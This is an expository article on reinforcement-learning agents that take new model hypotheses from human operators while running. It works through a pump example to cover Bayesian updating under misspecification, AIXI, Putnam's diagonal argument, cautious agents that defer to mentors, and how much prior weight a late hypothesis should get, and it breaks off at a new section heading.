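# Human operators who supply new hypotheses to a reinforcement-learning agent

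## Reinforcement learning, models and what counts as a hypothesis

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns how to act by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. Some agents use models of their surroundings to predict what an action will lead to. The operator, the person who works alongside such an agent, may know something that none of its models contains, such as that a valve sticks or that a disease spreads mainly through schools. In some human-machine teams, the operator can add that knowledge as a new model while the agent is running.

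An agent may need new hypotheses from a human operator because its designers cannot list every relevant model before it starts work. Huffman and Laird, in *Flexibly Instructable Agents*, thought it "nearly impossible" to program in advance all the knowledge that a general agent would need, and objected that engineers had to shut down and reprogram the systems of their day for each new task. Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter (2023), in *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents*, argue similarly that if an agent plans with a fixed set of models and the whole set is biased, more data from the environment may not correct the bias.

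### The agent and its models

A reinforcement-learning agent repeatedly picks an action and receives an observation and a reward from its environment, which is everything the agent interacts with. For example, an agent that runs a pump might set the pump every hour, read the water level in a tank, and earn a reward of 1 if the level is within a target band and 0 otherwise. The *history* is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A *policy* is a rule that maps each history to an action or to probabilities over actions.

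Each reward covers a single hour. The *value* of a policy is the total reward the agent can expect over the next H steps if it follows that policy from the present history. H is called the *horizon*. If the pump keeps the level in band with probability 0.5 each hour, the value over ten hours is 5.

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists policy, environment, reward and value as elements of reinforcement learning, and a model of the environment as an optional extra. The model is optional because an agent can learn by trial and error alone, keeping running estimates of which actions earn reward without predicting what the tank will do. An agent with a model can plan by computing the possible results of each action and their probabilities, then choosing the action with the highest expected total reward. Suppose the agent is using the main pump, earns a reward of 1 for each hour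 the tank's level holds, and has a backup pump that holds the level six hours in ten. Ten hours on the backup then have an expected reward of 6. The agent will switch to the backup if its model gives the main pump a 0.5 probability of holding the level each hour, but will stay with the main pump if that probability is 0.8, because the expected reward for ten hours is then 8.

An agent can use a model to plan at the moment of decision. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also describes "background planning", in which the model helps the agent improve its estimates of value. An agent that plans in either way can use a model supplied by an operator, but an agent that learns purely by trial and error cannot.

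### Weighing one model against another

An agent can hold several models at once, and together they form its *model class*. The pump agent has two. One gives a probability of 0.5 that the level will be in band in any given hour, and the other gives 0.3. For each model the agent stores a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. The agent's *belief* in a model is just this number. Its belief before it sees any evidence is the *prior*, which could be, for example, one half for each model.

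The agent's prediction is the *mixture*, the average of the models' predictions weighted by belief. At the start it is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.4. Suppose the level is in band in the first hour. Each model's *likelihood* is the probability it gave to that outcome, here 0.5 for the first model and 0.3 for the second. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the likelihood and divides by the mixture's probability, so that the beliefs again add up to 1. Belief in the first model rises to 0.25 / 0.4 = 0.625, and belief in the second falls to 0.375. These *posterior* beliefs become the priors for the next hour, for which the mixture is 0.425.

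*Log loss* gives a running score for the same comparison. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a model gave to what happened. It is zero if that probability was 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. In the first hour, the loss is 0.69 for the 0.5 model, 1.20 for the 0.3 model and 0.92 for the mixture. If the level leaves the band in the second hour, the 0.3 model does better, with a loss of 0.36 against 0.69 for the 0.5 model, because it gave that outcome a probability of 0.7. Over the two hours, the totals are 1.39 for the 0.5 model, 1.56 for the 0.3 model and 1.47 for the mixture. *Regret* is the agent's total loss minus that of a chosen hypothesis. Against the 0.5 model, it is 1.47 − 1.39 = 0.08.

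Multiplying likelihoods is equivalent to adding log losses, so a model's posterior is proportional to its prior times e to the power of minus its total loss. The mixture gives a whole history at least the probability that any one model gives it, multiplied by that model's prior. The mixture's regret against that model can therefore never exceed ln(1/prior), a standard bound that Yang-Zhao and colleagues take as their starting point. With a prior of one half, the limit is 0.69, however many hours pass. But the bound covers only models that were given some prior probability. It still holds under misspecification, when no model in the class is true, but then it guarantees only that the agent predicts nearly as well as its best model, which may predict badly.

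### What makes an input a hypothesis

A *hypothesis*, or candidate model, is a rule that gives probabilities for the next observation or reward, given the history and the action. An operator's hypothesis is one that a person supplies while the agent runs. In practice, what an operator says is a hypothesis if the agent can score it by log loss, which requires that some reading from the tank could count for or against it.

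People usually give such agents something other than hypotheses. Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, divide the life of an agent into four phases. In the first, development, specialists fix the states, the actions and the reward function, and design the model. In the second, learning, people contribute evaluative feedback, advice on actions, preferences and demonstrations. Retzlaff and colleagues add that many choices from the first phase are hard to change later. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) sorts methods by where human advice enters the learning process, and lists the values of actions, the reward, the choice of action and the policy, but not the model.

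*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 141 papers, classifies feedback by, among other things, what the person intends by it. The possible intents include "evaluate", "instruct" and "describe", but the survey's formalism turns even a description into a reward value attached to some behaviour. When the owner of a household robot tells it that certain wooden surfaces always need a special cleaner, the robot ends up with a score for ways of cleaning, but no prediction of what the ordinary cleaner would do to the wood.

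Rewards and preferences define what counts as good. An operator who presses a "good" button after a quiet hour is rewarding the agent, while one who claims that the agent will earn a reward of 1 in eight hours out of ten is making a forecast, which the results of the next ten hours can count for or against. *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) distinguishes demonstrations from advice by whether the teacher carries out the task. If the operator runs the pump by hand for a day, the agent gets a day of records it can use to score its existing models, but it doesn't get a new model.

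Overrides, in which the operator takes control from the agent, give the agent even less information. *UniIntervene++* (2026), a paper on robot learning, describes two systems that use them. HIL-SERL stores the human's corrective moves both with the demonstrations and with the robot's own experience. RLIF converts the moment of takeover into a negative reward. The robot therefore gets a record of what the human did instead, or a penalty, but not the human's reason for taking over.

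### Three hard cases

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, treat an instruction such as "Try the left valve" as a partial policy, which names an action for the situations where that action is available. The instruction assigns no probability to anything, so no observation can contradict it. The agent can still learn from it indirectly, since the operator presumably expects the left valve to work better. Sumers and colleagues build a listener that infers which rewards would have made the instruction worth giving, and they warn that this inference will go wrong if the listener has wrong assumptions about the speaker.

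It is simpler for the agent to ask the operator. Huffman and Laird give a sample dialogue in which an instructor tells their agent, Instructo-Soar, to push a button to turn on the light. The agent asks whether pushing the button causes the light to come on, and the instructor's "yes" gives it a prediction. Later the instructor forbids it to grasp red blocks and, when the agent asks why, explains that they are explosive. The prohibition covers only grasping, but that fact also bears on dropping the blocks or storing them near a heater.

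Sumers and colleagues measured this difference in simulations. Their listener chooses among mushrooms, three at a time out of nine kinds. The speaker can give either an instruction, which names a mushroom, or a description, which states what a feature is worth, such as minus 2 for blue. Instructions worked better when the listener had few choices to make, and descriptions worked better as the number grew. A description predicts reward, so it passes the test for a hypothesis. But this listener already holds every candidate set of feature values and only rules out those that conflict with the description, so the description adds nothing to its model class.

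An operator who says "The left valve sticks in cold weather" is making a claim that tank readings bear on, but the claim contains no probabilities. To turn it into a hypothesis the agent can use, someone has to specify how cold it must be, how often the valve sticks and how sticking affects the level. They might specify that below 5 °C, an hour that relies on the left valve ends in band with probability 0.4, and otherwise with probability 0.8. Najar and Chetouani trace the idea of a program that learns from advice to John McCarthy's "Advice Taker" of the 1950s. They divide the process into five steps, two of which translate the advice, first into the system's internal representation and then into a form the system can use. Another engineer would have chosen different probabilities, so if the hypothesis predicts badly, the fault may lie in the translation, and the operator may have been right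 about the valve.

The words "in", "if" and "when" don't indicate a hypothesis, because they can introduce an instruction for a situation that has not come up yet, such as "In cold weather, open the right valve first." Such instructions are common. Huffman and Laird report that 119 of the 508 instructions given to a student on a flight simulator concerned hypothetical situations.

When an operator says "I am 70% sure it sticks", the 70% is a degree of belief in a hypothesis, not a prediction about the valve. Suppose the level has a 0.4 probability of staying in band in every cold hour if the hypothesis is true, and 0.8 if it is false. An agent that adopts the operator's 70% predicts 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.52 for the first cold hour. It would also predict 0.52 if the operator had said that the valve sticks at random in 70% of cold hours. If the level then stays in band, belief in sticking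 drops from 0.70 to 0.54 in the first case, and the prediction for the next cold hour rises to 0.58. In the second case the prediction remains at 0.52, because a valve that sticks only some of the time is expected to have some good hours.

An agent can also use such a figure to steer exploration. *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does this by expressing human opinions in subjective logic, a calculus that represents uncertainty explicitly, and feeding them into the policy. If the agent instead adds the 70% to its beliefs, it can test the figure against every cold hour. Whether it should adopt the operator's figure unchanged depends on how much reason it has to trust the operator.

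### The forms a hypothesis can take

| Form | What the operator might say about the pump | What the agent still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | "In any hour the level is in band with probability 0.8." | An *entry weight*: the share of belief the new model starts with |
| Feature | "Look at whether it was below 5 °C." | Success rates above and below 5 °C, which it can estimate from the history |
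| New variable or action | "There is a bypass valve you can open." | A way to observe or perform it, and predictions that involve it |
| Prior over existing models | "The 0.5 model is a better bet than the 0.3 one." | A rule for how far to shift its own beliefs |

Only the full model meets the definition as it stands. The prior meets it once the operator assigns numerical weights, because the weights define a mixture, which gives probabilities like any other model. Features and new variables are parts, and a person or program must still build a hypothesis from them.

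Features matter because they are what the operator contributes in the experiments of Yang-Zhao and colleagues. In these experiments, a feature is a *predicate*, a yes-or-no question about the history. One test environment is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that plays at random, except that it plays rock again after winning with rock. Two predicates, whether the opponent played rock last time and whether the agent lost, are enough to capture this behaviour. The program builds a model whose states are the possible combinations of answers, and learns the probabilities for each state from play. This suits a human expert, who often knows which questions to ask but seldom knows the probabilities.

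### The pump after twenty hours

In the simplest version, the pump agent leaves the pump on one setting, so its models differ only in the probability of success. It starts with half its belief on the 0.5 model and half on the 0.3 model. The level is in band in sixteen of the first twenty hours. The first model predicted about ten successes and the second about six. The operator then proposes a third model, which gives a success probability of 0.8 for every hour.

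The operator's proposal is a full model, so from hour twenty-one onwards the agent can score it in the same way as the two existing models. The twenty hours already on record are harder to interpret. The proposed figure of 0.8 exactly matches the record of sixteen out of twenty. If the operator took the figure from the manufacturer's data sheet, the match is real evidence for the new model. If the operator read it off the agent's own log, a good fit to that log was guaranteed and is little evidence. The agent receives the same number in both cases and has to choose an entry weight for the model before the next hour begins.

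## What the agent cannot learn when the right hypothesis is missing

Suppose the pump keeps the level in band with probability 0.8, which matches the record of sixteen good hours in twenty. The two models the agent had before the operator spoke up put this probability at 0.5 and 0.3. Each good hour multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.5 model by 5/3, and each bad hour multiplies them by 5/7. After twenty hours the odds are about 920 to 1. Because the agent started with equal belief in both models, it is now 99.9% sure of the 0.5 model, which is false.

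### Three kinds of uncertainty

The 99.9% covers only the agent's uncertainty about which of its own models is right. Observations reduce this uncertainty.

Uncertainty from chance is different because no amount of data can remove it. Even if an agent had correctly estimated the probability of a good hour at 0.8, it could not predict with certainty whether the next hour would be good.

The agent assigns no probability to the possibility that every model in its class is wrong. Suppose it has two models, one giving each hour a 0.5 chance of being good and the other a 0.3 chance, and it sees sixteen good hours in twenty. Sixteen or more would occur about six times in a thousand if the first model were true, and about six times in a million if the second were. Anyone who looked at both figures would suspect both models. But Bayes' rule only compares the models with each other, and it rescales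 the agent's beliefs to add up to 1 after every update, which removes any sign that both are doing badly.

The running score doesn't reveal the problem either. The 0.5 model has a log loss of 0.69 in every hour, good or bad, so its total of 13.9 after twenty hours is exactly what it would be if the model were true. The total looks poor only when compared with the 10.0 that the 0.8 model would have scored, and the agent doesn't have that model. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (Wu, 2026) makes a related point about human learners, that updating explains how their confidence in a causal claim changes but not how they got the idea of a cause.

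### The convergence theorem and its condition

The usual reason for trusting a Bayesian mixture is a theorem that Marcus Hutter published in 2005 and that Yang-Zhao and colleagues restate. Let μ be the true environment. At each step, take the difference between the probability that μ gives to each possible outcome and the probability that the mixture gives to it, square the differences and add them up. The theorem limits the expected total of these squared errors over n steps. It is at most the smallest value, over all models ρ in the class, of

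ln(1/w(ρ)) + KL(μ‖ρ)

Here w(ρ) is the prior of ρ, and KL is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, the expected extra log loss of ρ over the n steps compared with μ.

If μ is in the class, we can choose ρ = μ. The divergence is then zero and the bound is ln(1/w(μ)), the same as the bound on the mixture's regret. This bound doesn't depend on n, so the errors must tend to zero. However, the theorem covers only the actions the agent takes, so an agent that never runs the backup pump can stay wrong about it indefinitely.

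The pump agent doesn't meet the condition that μ is in the class, which researchers call *realizability*. Its nearest model is the 0.5 one, whose divergence from the truth grows by 0.19 every hour. The limit on total error is therefore about 4.5 after twenty hours and 193 after a thousand. The actual error grows almost as fast. Once the agent has settled on 0.5, its probability for each of the two outcomes is off by 0.3, which adds 2 × 0.3² = 0.18 per hour for as long as the pump runs.

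### Belief gathers on the least bad model

Realizability is an implausible assumption outside games and simulations. Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that the physical world is far more complex than any agent inside it, so a hypothesis class that included an exact description of the world would be intractably large.

*Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) describes early results by Berk on Bayesian updating when the right hypothesis is missing. If observations are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, then under fairly strong restrictions, belief concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. Shalizi extends this to observations that depend on one another in complicated ways, which is closer to an agent's situation, although his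 processes contain no actions.

In his result, each hypothesis has a divergence rate, and belief in it shrinks exponentially at its own rate minus the lowest rate in the class. For the pump, the rates are 0.53 per hour for the 0.3 model and 0.19 per hour for the 0.5 model. The difference is 0.34 per hour, or 6.83 over twenty hours, and e^6.83 gives the earlier figure of 920 to 1.

The result holds only under certain conditions, some of which involve the prior and the true process together. Shalizi could find no condition on the prior alone that would guarantee convergence. The agent's belief may also never settle on a single model. If the pump's true rate were about 0.397, the two models would be equally bad, and the agent would drift back and forth between near-certainty in one and near-certainty in the other.

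Shalizi's worked example also shows that a single missing predicate can make every hypothesis wrong. His "even process" produces 0s and 1s in which the 1s always come in runs of even length. The hypotheses are models that look back a fixed number of steps, and all of them are wrong because a long enough run of 1s fills the whole window and hides where the run began. Longer windows make the error rarer but never remove it. The missing predicate is whether the current run of 1s is odd in length, and adding it is enough to build an exact model. If the length is odd, the next digit is certainly 1, and otherwise it is 1 half the time. An operator who thought of this predicate could give it to the agent, which could not get it from any amount of data.

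"Least bad" here refers to log loss, and the model with the lowest log loss in the class can still lead to bad decisions. Aryal, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, warn that a misspecified agent can become "confidently wrong" and that its beliefs may not become useful for choosing actions. If the pump agent also has the backup pump, which it knows holds the level six hours in ten, it switches to the backup because it trusts the 0.5 model. It then loses two good hours in every ten and stops collecting data on the main pump.

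### Why a new hypothesis should make the agent less sure

*Entropy* measures how undecided an agent is between its models. Each belief is multiplied by minus its natural logarithm, and the results are added to give the entropy in units called nats. The pump agent started at 0.69 nats, the maximum for two models. By the twentieth hour its entropy had fallen to 0.008.

Suppose the operator now supplies the 0.8 model, and the agent gives it a third of its belief and scales the other two models down to share the rest. One third is only for illustration, and how large the entry weight should be is a separate question. Entropy jumps from 0.008 to 0.64 nats, almost its value before the agent had seen anything.

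The operator's new hypothesis leaves the odds between the two original models at 920 to 1, so the agent has kept everything it learned about them in twenty hours. The figure of 0.008 measured only how strongly the agent preferred one of those models to the other, not how well it understood the pump. The agent now represents an error it previously had no measure of as uncertainty between models, which data can reduce.

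The mixture's predictions improve at once, with its probability of a good hour rising from 0.50 to 0.60. If the true rate is 0.8, the expected log loss falls from 0.69 to 0.59 per hour, where the lowest possible is 0.50. The agent now rates the main pump as highly as the backup. If it keeps the main pump running and the next twenty hours also include sixteen good ones, its belief in the 0.8 model rises to 0.96 and entropy falls to 0.17.

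A rise in entropy does not show that a new model is good. A model that gave a probability of 0.1 would also raise entropy to 0.64 if it were added with a third of the belief, and it would lower the prediction to 0.37. Low entropy does not show that the agent's existing models are good, either. An agent programmed to ask for help only when its entropy was high would not have asked at hour twenty, when it most needed help.

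### An agent that already holds every computable model

An agent that started with every hypothesis would never need an operator to supply one. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI comes close, because its model class contains every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. Each environment gets a prior weight of 2^-K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. AIXI plans by considering every possible sequence of actions and outcomes up to its horizon.

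The weighting comes from a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, trace it to Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the observations and Ockham's preference for simple ones. They think Solomonoff arguably solved the problem of formalising optimal induction.

AIXI would have the 0.8 model from the start, so the convergence theorem would apply. An operator could still save it time. If the shortest program for the 0.8 model were 20 bits longer than the one for the 0.5 model, the prior odds against the 0.8 model would be about a million to one. The evidence favours the 0.8 model by 0.19 nats per hour, so the two models would become equally probable after about 72 hours.

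No computer can run AIXI. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proves the stronger result that no program can produce a series of guesses guaranteed to settle eventually on AIXI's choices. Programs can settle on choices within any given margin of the best, but there is no general way to tell when they have settled. Leike concludes that AIXI is better read as a description of strong AI than as a recipe for building it. Every approximation of AIXI that anyone has run uses a limited class of models, so it can lack the right hypothesis.

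Even AIXI, the ideal agent, lacks some hypotheses. It assumes that its environment is computable but is not computable itself, so its hypothesis class contains no world with another AIXI in it. Holding the true hypothesis also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Leike constructs a "dogmatic" prior that locks the agent into a bad policy for as long as that policy brings in some reward.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

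In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that every agent a computer can run leaves out some hypothesis. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) presents the argument. Any program that assigns probabilities to sequences of 0s and 1s can be used to build a sequence. The first digit is 0. Each later digit is 1 if the program gives a 1 a probability below one half, and 0 otherwise.

A computer can generate this sequence by running the program and always choosing the digit to which the program gives the lower probability. The program therefore never gives more than one half to the digit that comes next, so the probability it gives to the sequence so far falls by at least half with every new digit and shrinks towards zero. If the program had given the whole sequence any positive probability at the start, its predictions would eventually have risen above one half, so it must have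 given the sequence a probability of zero.

The sequence is easy to find for the two-model pump agent. Let 1 stand for a good hour and 0 for a bad one. The agent's prediction always lies between 0.3 and 0.5, so every digit after the first is a 1. The agent can therefore never learn the plausible case of a pump that fails in its first hour and then works perfectly.

An operator can fill that gap by adding a model of such a pump. The enlarged agent is still a program, so it has a diagonal sequence of its own. If a program could also reproduce the operator's suggestions, the same argument applies to the agent and the operator together. I take this as a reason to keep the model class open, because no list of hypotheses is complete. But the argument doesn't show that any particular gap matters in practice.

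Neth also concludes that two agents with different computable approximations of Solomonoff's prior could see the same evidence and still move towards complete disagreement, because the approximations can differ over which sequences get a probability of zero. Solomonoff's prior depends on the programming language used to measure length. Its defenders reply that different versions come to agree as data accumulate, but that guarantee does not extend to computable approximations.

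### Acting cautiously about unknown dangers

An agent that can't list every danger might still avoid doing things that have never been done. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent that considers its most probable models, adding them in order until their combined probability passes a threshold β. It then picks the policy with the best worst-case value over those models. It also has a mentor, either a human or a policy known to be safe, that can choose actions for it. The more reward the agent calculates the mentor might gain above its own pessimistic estimate, the more likely it is to defer to the mentor.

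Suppose the tank has never burst. Besides the true model, the class contains a second model that makes the same predictions until the tank bursts and then predicts zero reward forever. Both models have predicted the record equally well, so the evidence can't lower belief in one relative to the other. If β is close enough to 1, the agent still considers the second model. Any plan that bursts the tank then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent avoids it by choosing another plan or deferring to the mentor.

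Nobody has to tell the agent that bursting is bad, or what bursting is. The probability that the agent never causes the first burst by its own choice is at least 1 − (1 − β)/(c × w), where w is the prior of the true model and c is the twin's prior divided by w. Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability that the agent defers to the mentor falls to zero.

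If w is 0.1 and c is 0.01, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.99999, so the agent has to plan around almost every model it hasn't ruled out. This pessimism discourages exploration, which is why the agent needs a mentor. Cohen and Hutter give no practical algorithm except for very simple model classes. They also assume that the class contains the true environment and versions of it that end in disaster, but a class large enough to make that assumption safe is too large to compute with.

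Pessimism does not help the pump agent at hour twenty. With β = 0.95, the 0.5 model alone passes the threshold, so the agent behaves as before. With β = 0.9999, it must also consider the 0.3 model, so it plans for three good hours in ten when it should expect eight. A mentor might keep the main pump running, but the agent could learn that this gives better results than it expected only if some model in its class allowed for them.

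### Sets of probabilities

A hypothesis can also be made less specific, which makes it more likely to be true. In Appel and Kosoy's framework, a model assigns to each action a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The model is true if the environment always follows some distribution in the set. Which distribution it follows can change at each step, even in response to the agent's earlier actions. For example, the hypothesis that the pump's rate is between 0.7 and 0.9 in any hour is true if the rate is always 0.8, and also if the rate drifts with the weather within that range.

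An agent that uses such a model plans for the worst case in the set. With a range of 0.7 to 0.9, the agent counts on seven good hours in ten from the main pump and prefers it to the backup. A range of 0.3 to 0.9 is less likely to be wrong but guarantees only three good hours in ten, so the agent would switch to the backup and lose reward. Appel and Kosoy therefore measure regret against the best worst-case reward that a true model guarantees. This standard is less demanding than the usual comparison with the best policy. If several models in the class are true, an agent with low regret against all of them earns at least about as much reward as the most favourable one guarantees.

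This approach weakens the realizability assumption but does not remove it. If every set in the class stops at 0.5, the class is still wrong about the pump. Appel and Kosoy prove that their method learns with few mistakes, but their algorithm is too inefficient to run on large problems. Aryal and colleagues built a working agent based on a related theory, infra-Bayesianism, which can average over some models by belief and use the worst case for models it has no sensible way to weight. In an environment designed to contain that second kind of uncertainty, the agent had lower worst-case regret than classical agents. The agent is a proof of concept and handles only problems in which the situation doesn't change from one decision to the next.

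Sets of probabilities could suit operators well, because someone who can't defend the figure 0.8 may be quite sure of "at least 0.7". The agent could plan with that claim, but it couldn't score it by log loss as it scores its other models, because a range doesn't give a single probability to what happened.

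## How much belief to give a hypothesis that arrives late

At hour twenty, the pump agent must decide how much belief to give the operator's 0.8 model. It can't get this number from Bayes' rule, which only redistributes belief among hypotheses that already have some. A hypothesis outside the model class has a probability of zero, and multiplying zero by any likelihood still gives zero. An agent that followed the rule strictly would therefore ignore the operator's model forever, however accurate the model's predictions were.

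The agent can instead depart from Bayes' rule once, when the new hypothesis arrives, and return to the rule in the next hour. To do this, it has to choose a starting weight for the hypothesis and decide whether that weight should depend on how well the hypothesis fits the twenty hours already recorded. Depending on the decision, the 0.8 model starts with anywhere from 0.33 to 0.98 of the agent's belief.

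### Old evidence and new theories

Philosophers of science discuss this choice as two problems. The *problem of new theories* is that Bayesian reasoning has no step for adding a theory. The *problem of old evidence*, which Clark Glymour identified in 1980, is that facts scientists already knew cannot support a new theory under Bayesian reasoning, although such facts have often counted as strong support. A Bayesian who has already updated on a fact is certain of it, so updating on it again changes nothing. *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) starts with the problem of new theories, because a theory needs some probability before any evidence can raise it.

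Their example is a food inspector who orders five dishes in a restaurant and tests each one for salmonella. She has two hypotheses. In a clean kitchen each dish has a 1% chance of infection, and in a careless one the chance is 20%. All five dishes test positive. That result has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ for a clean kitchen and 0.00032 for a careless one, so the odds shift towards carelessness by a factor of more than three million. But 0.00032 is also very small, and the inspector thinks of a third hypothesis, that her test strips were contaminated and would have turned positive on anything. This gives the five results a probability of 1. If all three hypotheses have equal priors, contaminated strips are now 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen.

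She has given the new hypothesis *full credit* for old data, scoring it on the whole record as if she had held it from the start. The pump agent could do the same. The twenty hours are 47 times as probable under the 0.8 model as under the 0.5 model, so if all three models have equal priors, belief in the 0.8 model immediately rises to 0.98.

Full credit for fitting past data is easy to abuse. Suppose someone proposes a hypothesis that lists the twenty outcomes exactly as they happened and then predicts that the pump will fail in hour twenty-one. This hypothesis gives the record a probability of 1, while the agent's two original models together gave it about one in two million. Even with a prior of 0.001, the hypothesis ends up with more than 0.999 of the agent's belief, and the agent becomes nearly certain of a failure it has no evidence for. Few operators would propose anything so crude,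 but an operator who keeps adjusting a model until it fits the log does a milder version of the same thing.

The inspector also thought of her hypothesis because of the data, so that alone can't disqualify a late hypothesis. The relevant difference is how easily the hypothesis could have failed. Contaminated strips would not have explained a result of three positive dishes out of five, whereas anyone can write a list to match any record.

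### A reserve for hypotheses nobody has formulated

In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony suggested that a Bayesian should work with the hypotheses that people have seriously proposed, plus a *catch-all hypothesis*, the claim that the true hypothesis is one nobody has formulated yet. John Earman later described a new theory as "shaved off" from the catch-all. The new theory's prior is subtracted from the catch-all's, and the priors of the older theories don't change.

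The catch-all makes no predictions, so the agent can't compute its likelihood. Shimony thought the catch-all should not have a numerical prior either. Wenmackers and Romeijn follow him in their approach, *open-minded Bayesianism*, which has several versions.

In the *vocal* version, the agent uses one symbol, τ, for the catch-all's prior and another for its likelihood. Both symbols appear in every posterior. They cancel when the agent compares two formulated hypotheses, so it can still calculate that one is 920 times as probable as the other. But it can't calculate a numerical probability for either one, and a pump agent needs those probabilities to compute expected reward.

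In the *silent* version, the agent leaves the catch-all out of its calculations and treats every probability as conditional on the truth being in its current class. When a new hypothesis arrives, the agent gives it any entry weight p between 0 and 1 and multiplies its belief in each existing hypothesis by 1 − p. The agent can instead pick a prior for the new hypothesis as of hour zero and calculate the entry weight from the record. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) call this the *retroactive* variant in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* and point out that it gives the agent exactly the same freedom. For example, an entry weight of one third for the 0.8 model corresponds to a retroactive prior of about 0.005.

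Wenmackers and Romeijn object that with so much freedom, it is unclear whether the old evidence has any effect. They prefer a *hybrid* in which the agent stays silent about the catch-all between arrivals. When a newcomer appears, the agent takes a prior for it out of the catch-all's share, scores it on the whole record and then goes silent again. The newcomer therefore gets full credit for old data. As Sterkenburg and de Heide read it, the hybrid also limits the newcomers' priors, which can never total more than τ if τ is a definite number.

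In all these versions, adding a new model leaves the odds between the old ones unchanged, as when the pump agent kept its odds at 920 to 1. The arrival of a new model is no evidence about which of the old ones is better. Polson and Sokolov (2025), in *Bayesian Double Descent*, describe the same property in ordinary statistical model comparison, where the statistician Dennis Lindley called adding a model "extending the conversation".

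The food inspector's two original hypotheses, a clean kitchen and a careless one, both assumed that the test strips were good. Her odds between those hypotheses remain at three million to one, but she is now 99.97% sure that the strips were contaminated, and results from contaminated strips are not evidence about the kitchen. If she thought a clean kitchen and a careless one equally likely at the start, and sees no link between bad strips and bad kitchens, her probability that the kitchen is clean returns to almost one half. An operator who tells the pump agent that its level sensor may be stuck would have a similar effect. The agent should keep its odds between the old models but stop basing its beliefs about the pump on them.

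### Charging a hypothesis for its length

Another way to weight a late hypothesis is to use Solomonoff's prior of 2^-K, because K, the length of the hypothesis's shortest program, doesn't depend on when anyone thought of it. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that this formally solves the problem of new theories. An agent that can only handle some of the computable hypotheses would give each addition its universal prior and then update it on all the past data, as if it had been in the class from the start.

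A hypothesis that merely lists the data has a lower prior because its description must include the list. If writing down the twenty outcomes takes 20 bits, the prior is lower by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million. The list fit the record better than the 0.5 model by exactly that factor, so each ends up with about half of the belief. That is much better than giving the list 0.999, but the agent still takes it seriously. Rathmanner and Hutter's example is the ancient model of the planets, which needed complicated epicycles to match the observations and was replaced by Copernicus's simpler model.

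The same accounting can handle an operator who copied the success rate from the agent's log. The operator would have copied whatever rate was there, and for twenty hours there are 21 possible rates, from no good hours to twenty. The agent can allow for this by dividing the newcomer's prior by 21, a penalty of about 4.4 bits. With full credit, the 0.8 model then gets 0.69 of the belief instead of 0.98. The penalty would be a mistake if the figure came from the manufacturer's data sheet.

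The agent can't compute K, because no program can find the length of the shortest program for every hypothesis. It could count the bits in the operator's description instead, but that length depends on the vocabulary. An operator who has already defined a predicate called "maintenance day" can refer to it in one short phrase, even if its definition is a list of dates chosen to match the pump's failures. The agent would have to count the bits in the definition too.

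### How a stream of newcomers can block convergence

A Bayesian agent's predictions converge on the truth if its class of hypotheses is fixed and contains the true one. Sterkenburg and de Heide take this guarantee from a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, and ask whether it also holds for open-minded agents once someone has proposed the true hypothesis.

This is true if there is a limit on how many new hypotheses will ever arrive. After the last one, the agent does ordinary Bayesian updating over a fixed class of hypotheses. But the operator can't tell when the class already contains the true hypothesis, and may keep proposing alternatives indefinitely.

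The silent version then fails in a simple case. Suppose a pump holds its level in any given hour with probability 0.9, and the agent already has the correct model. New hypotheses keep arriving forever, each predicting certain failure in the next hour, and the agent gives each one an entry weight of 0.2. The agent's probability of failure is then at least 0.2 infinitely often, although the true probability is 0.1. The silent version allows this because it places no limit on p.

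Sterkenburg and de Heide show that the hybrid can fail too, even though all newcomers have to share the catch-all's prior. In their example, the data are tosses of a fair coin and the agent already has the fair-coin hypothesis. Each newcomer takes half of whatever prior the catch-all has left. It gives the record of tosses so far a probability of 1 and makes a lopsided forecast for the next toss. The newcomers' priors halve each time, but if the other hypotheses predict every toss at one half, the probability they give to the record also halves with every toss. Lengthening the wait before each newcomer by one more toss is therefore enough to cancel the smaller prior. Every newcomer then enters with more than half of the agent's belief and pulls the next prediction well away from one half. This happens however the coin lands, so the agent is certain never to converge.

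This is surprising because the true hypothesis never loses its original share of the prior. But the convergence theorem requires that the predictions the agent actually made gave the data at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the true hypothesis gave them. In the coin example they did not, because the agent made them before it had the hypotheses that later fitted the data so well. Full credit weights those hypotheses as if the agent had been using them to predict from the start.

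The example is a worst case. Sterkenburg and de Heide accept that a sensible inquirer would look for new hypotheses mainly when the current ones fit badly, and they leave the rule for accepting new ones to future work. Still, an operator who revises a model after every bad shift, refitting it to the whole log each time, would come fairly close to the example.

### Counting only what happens after arrival

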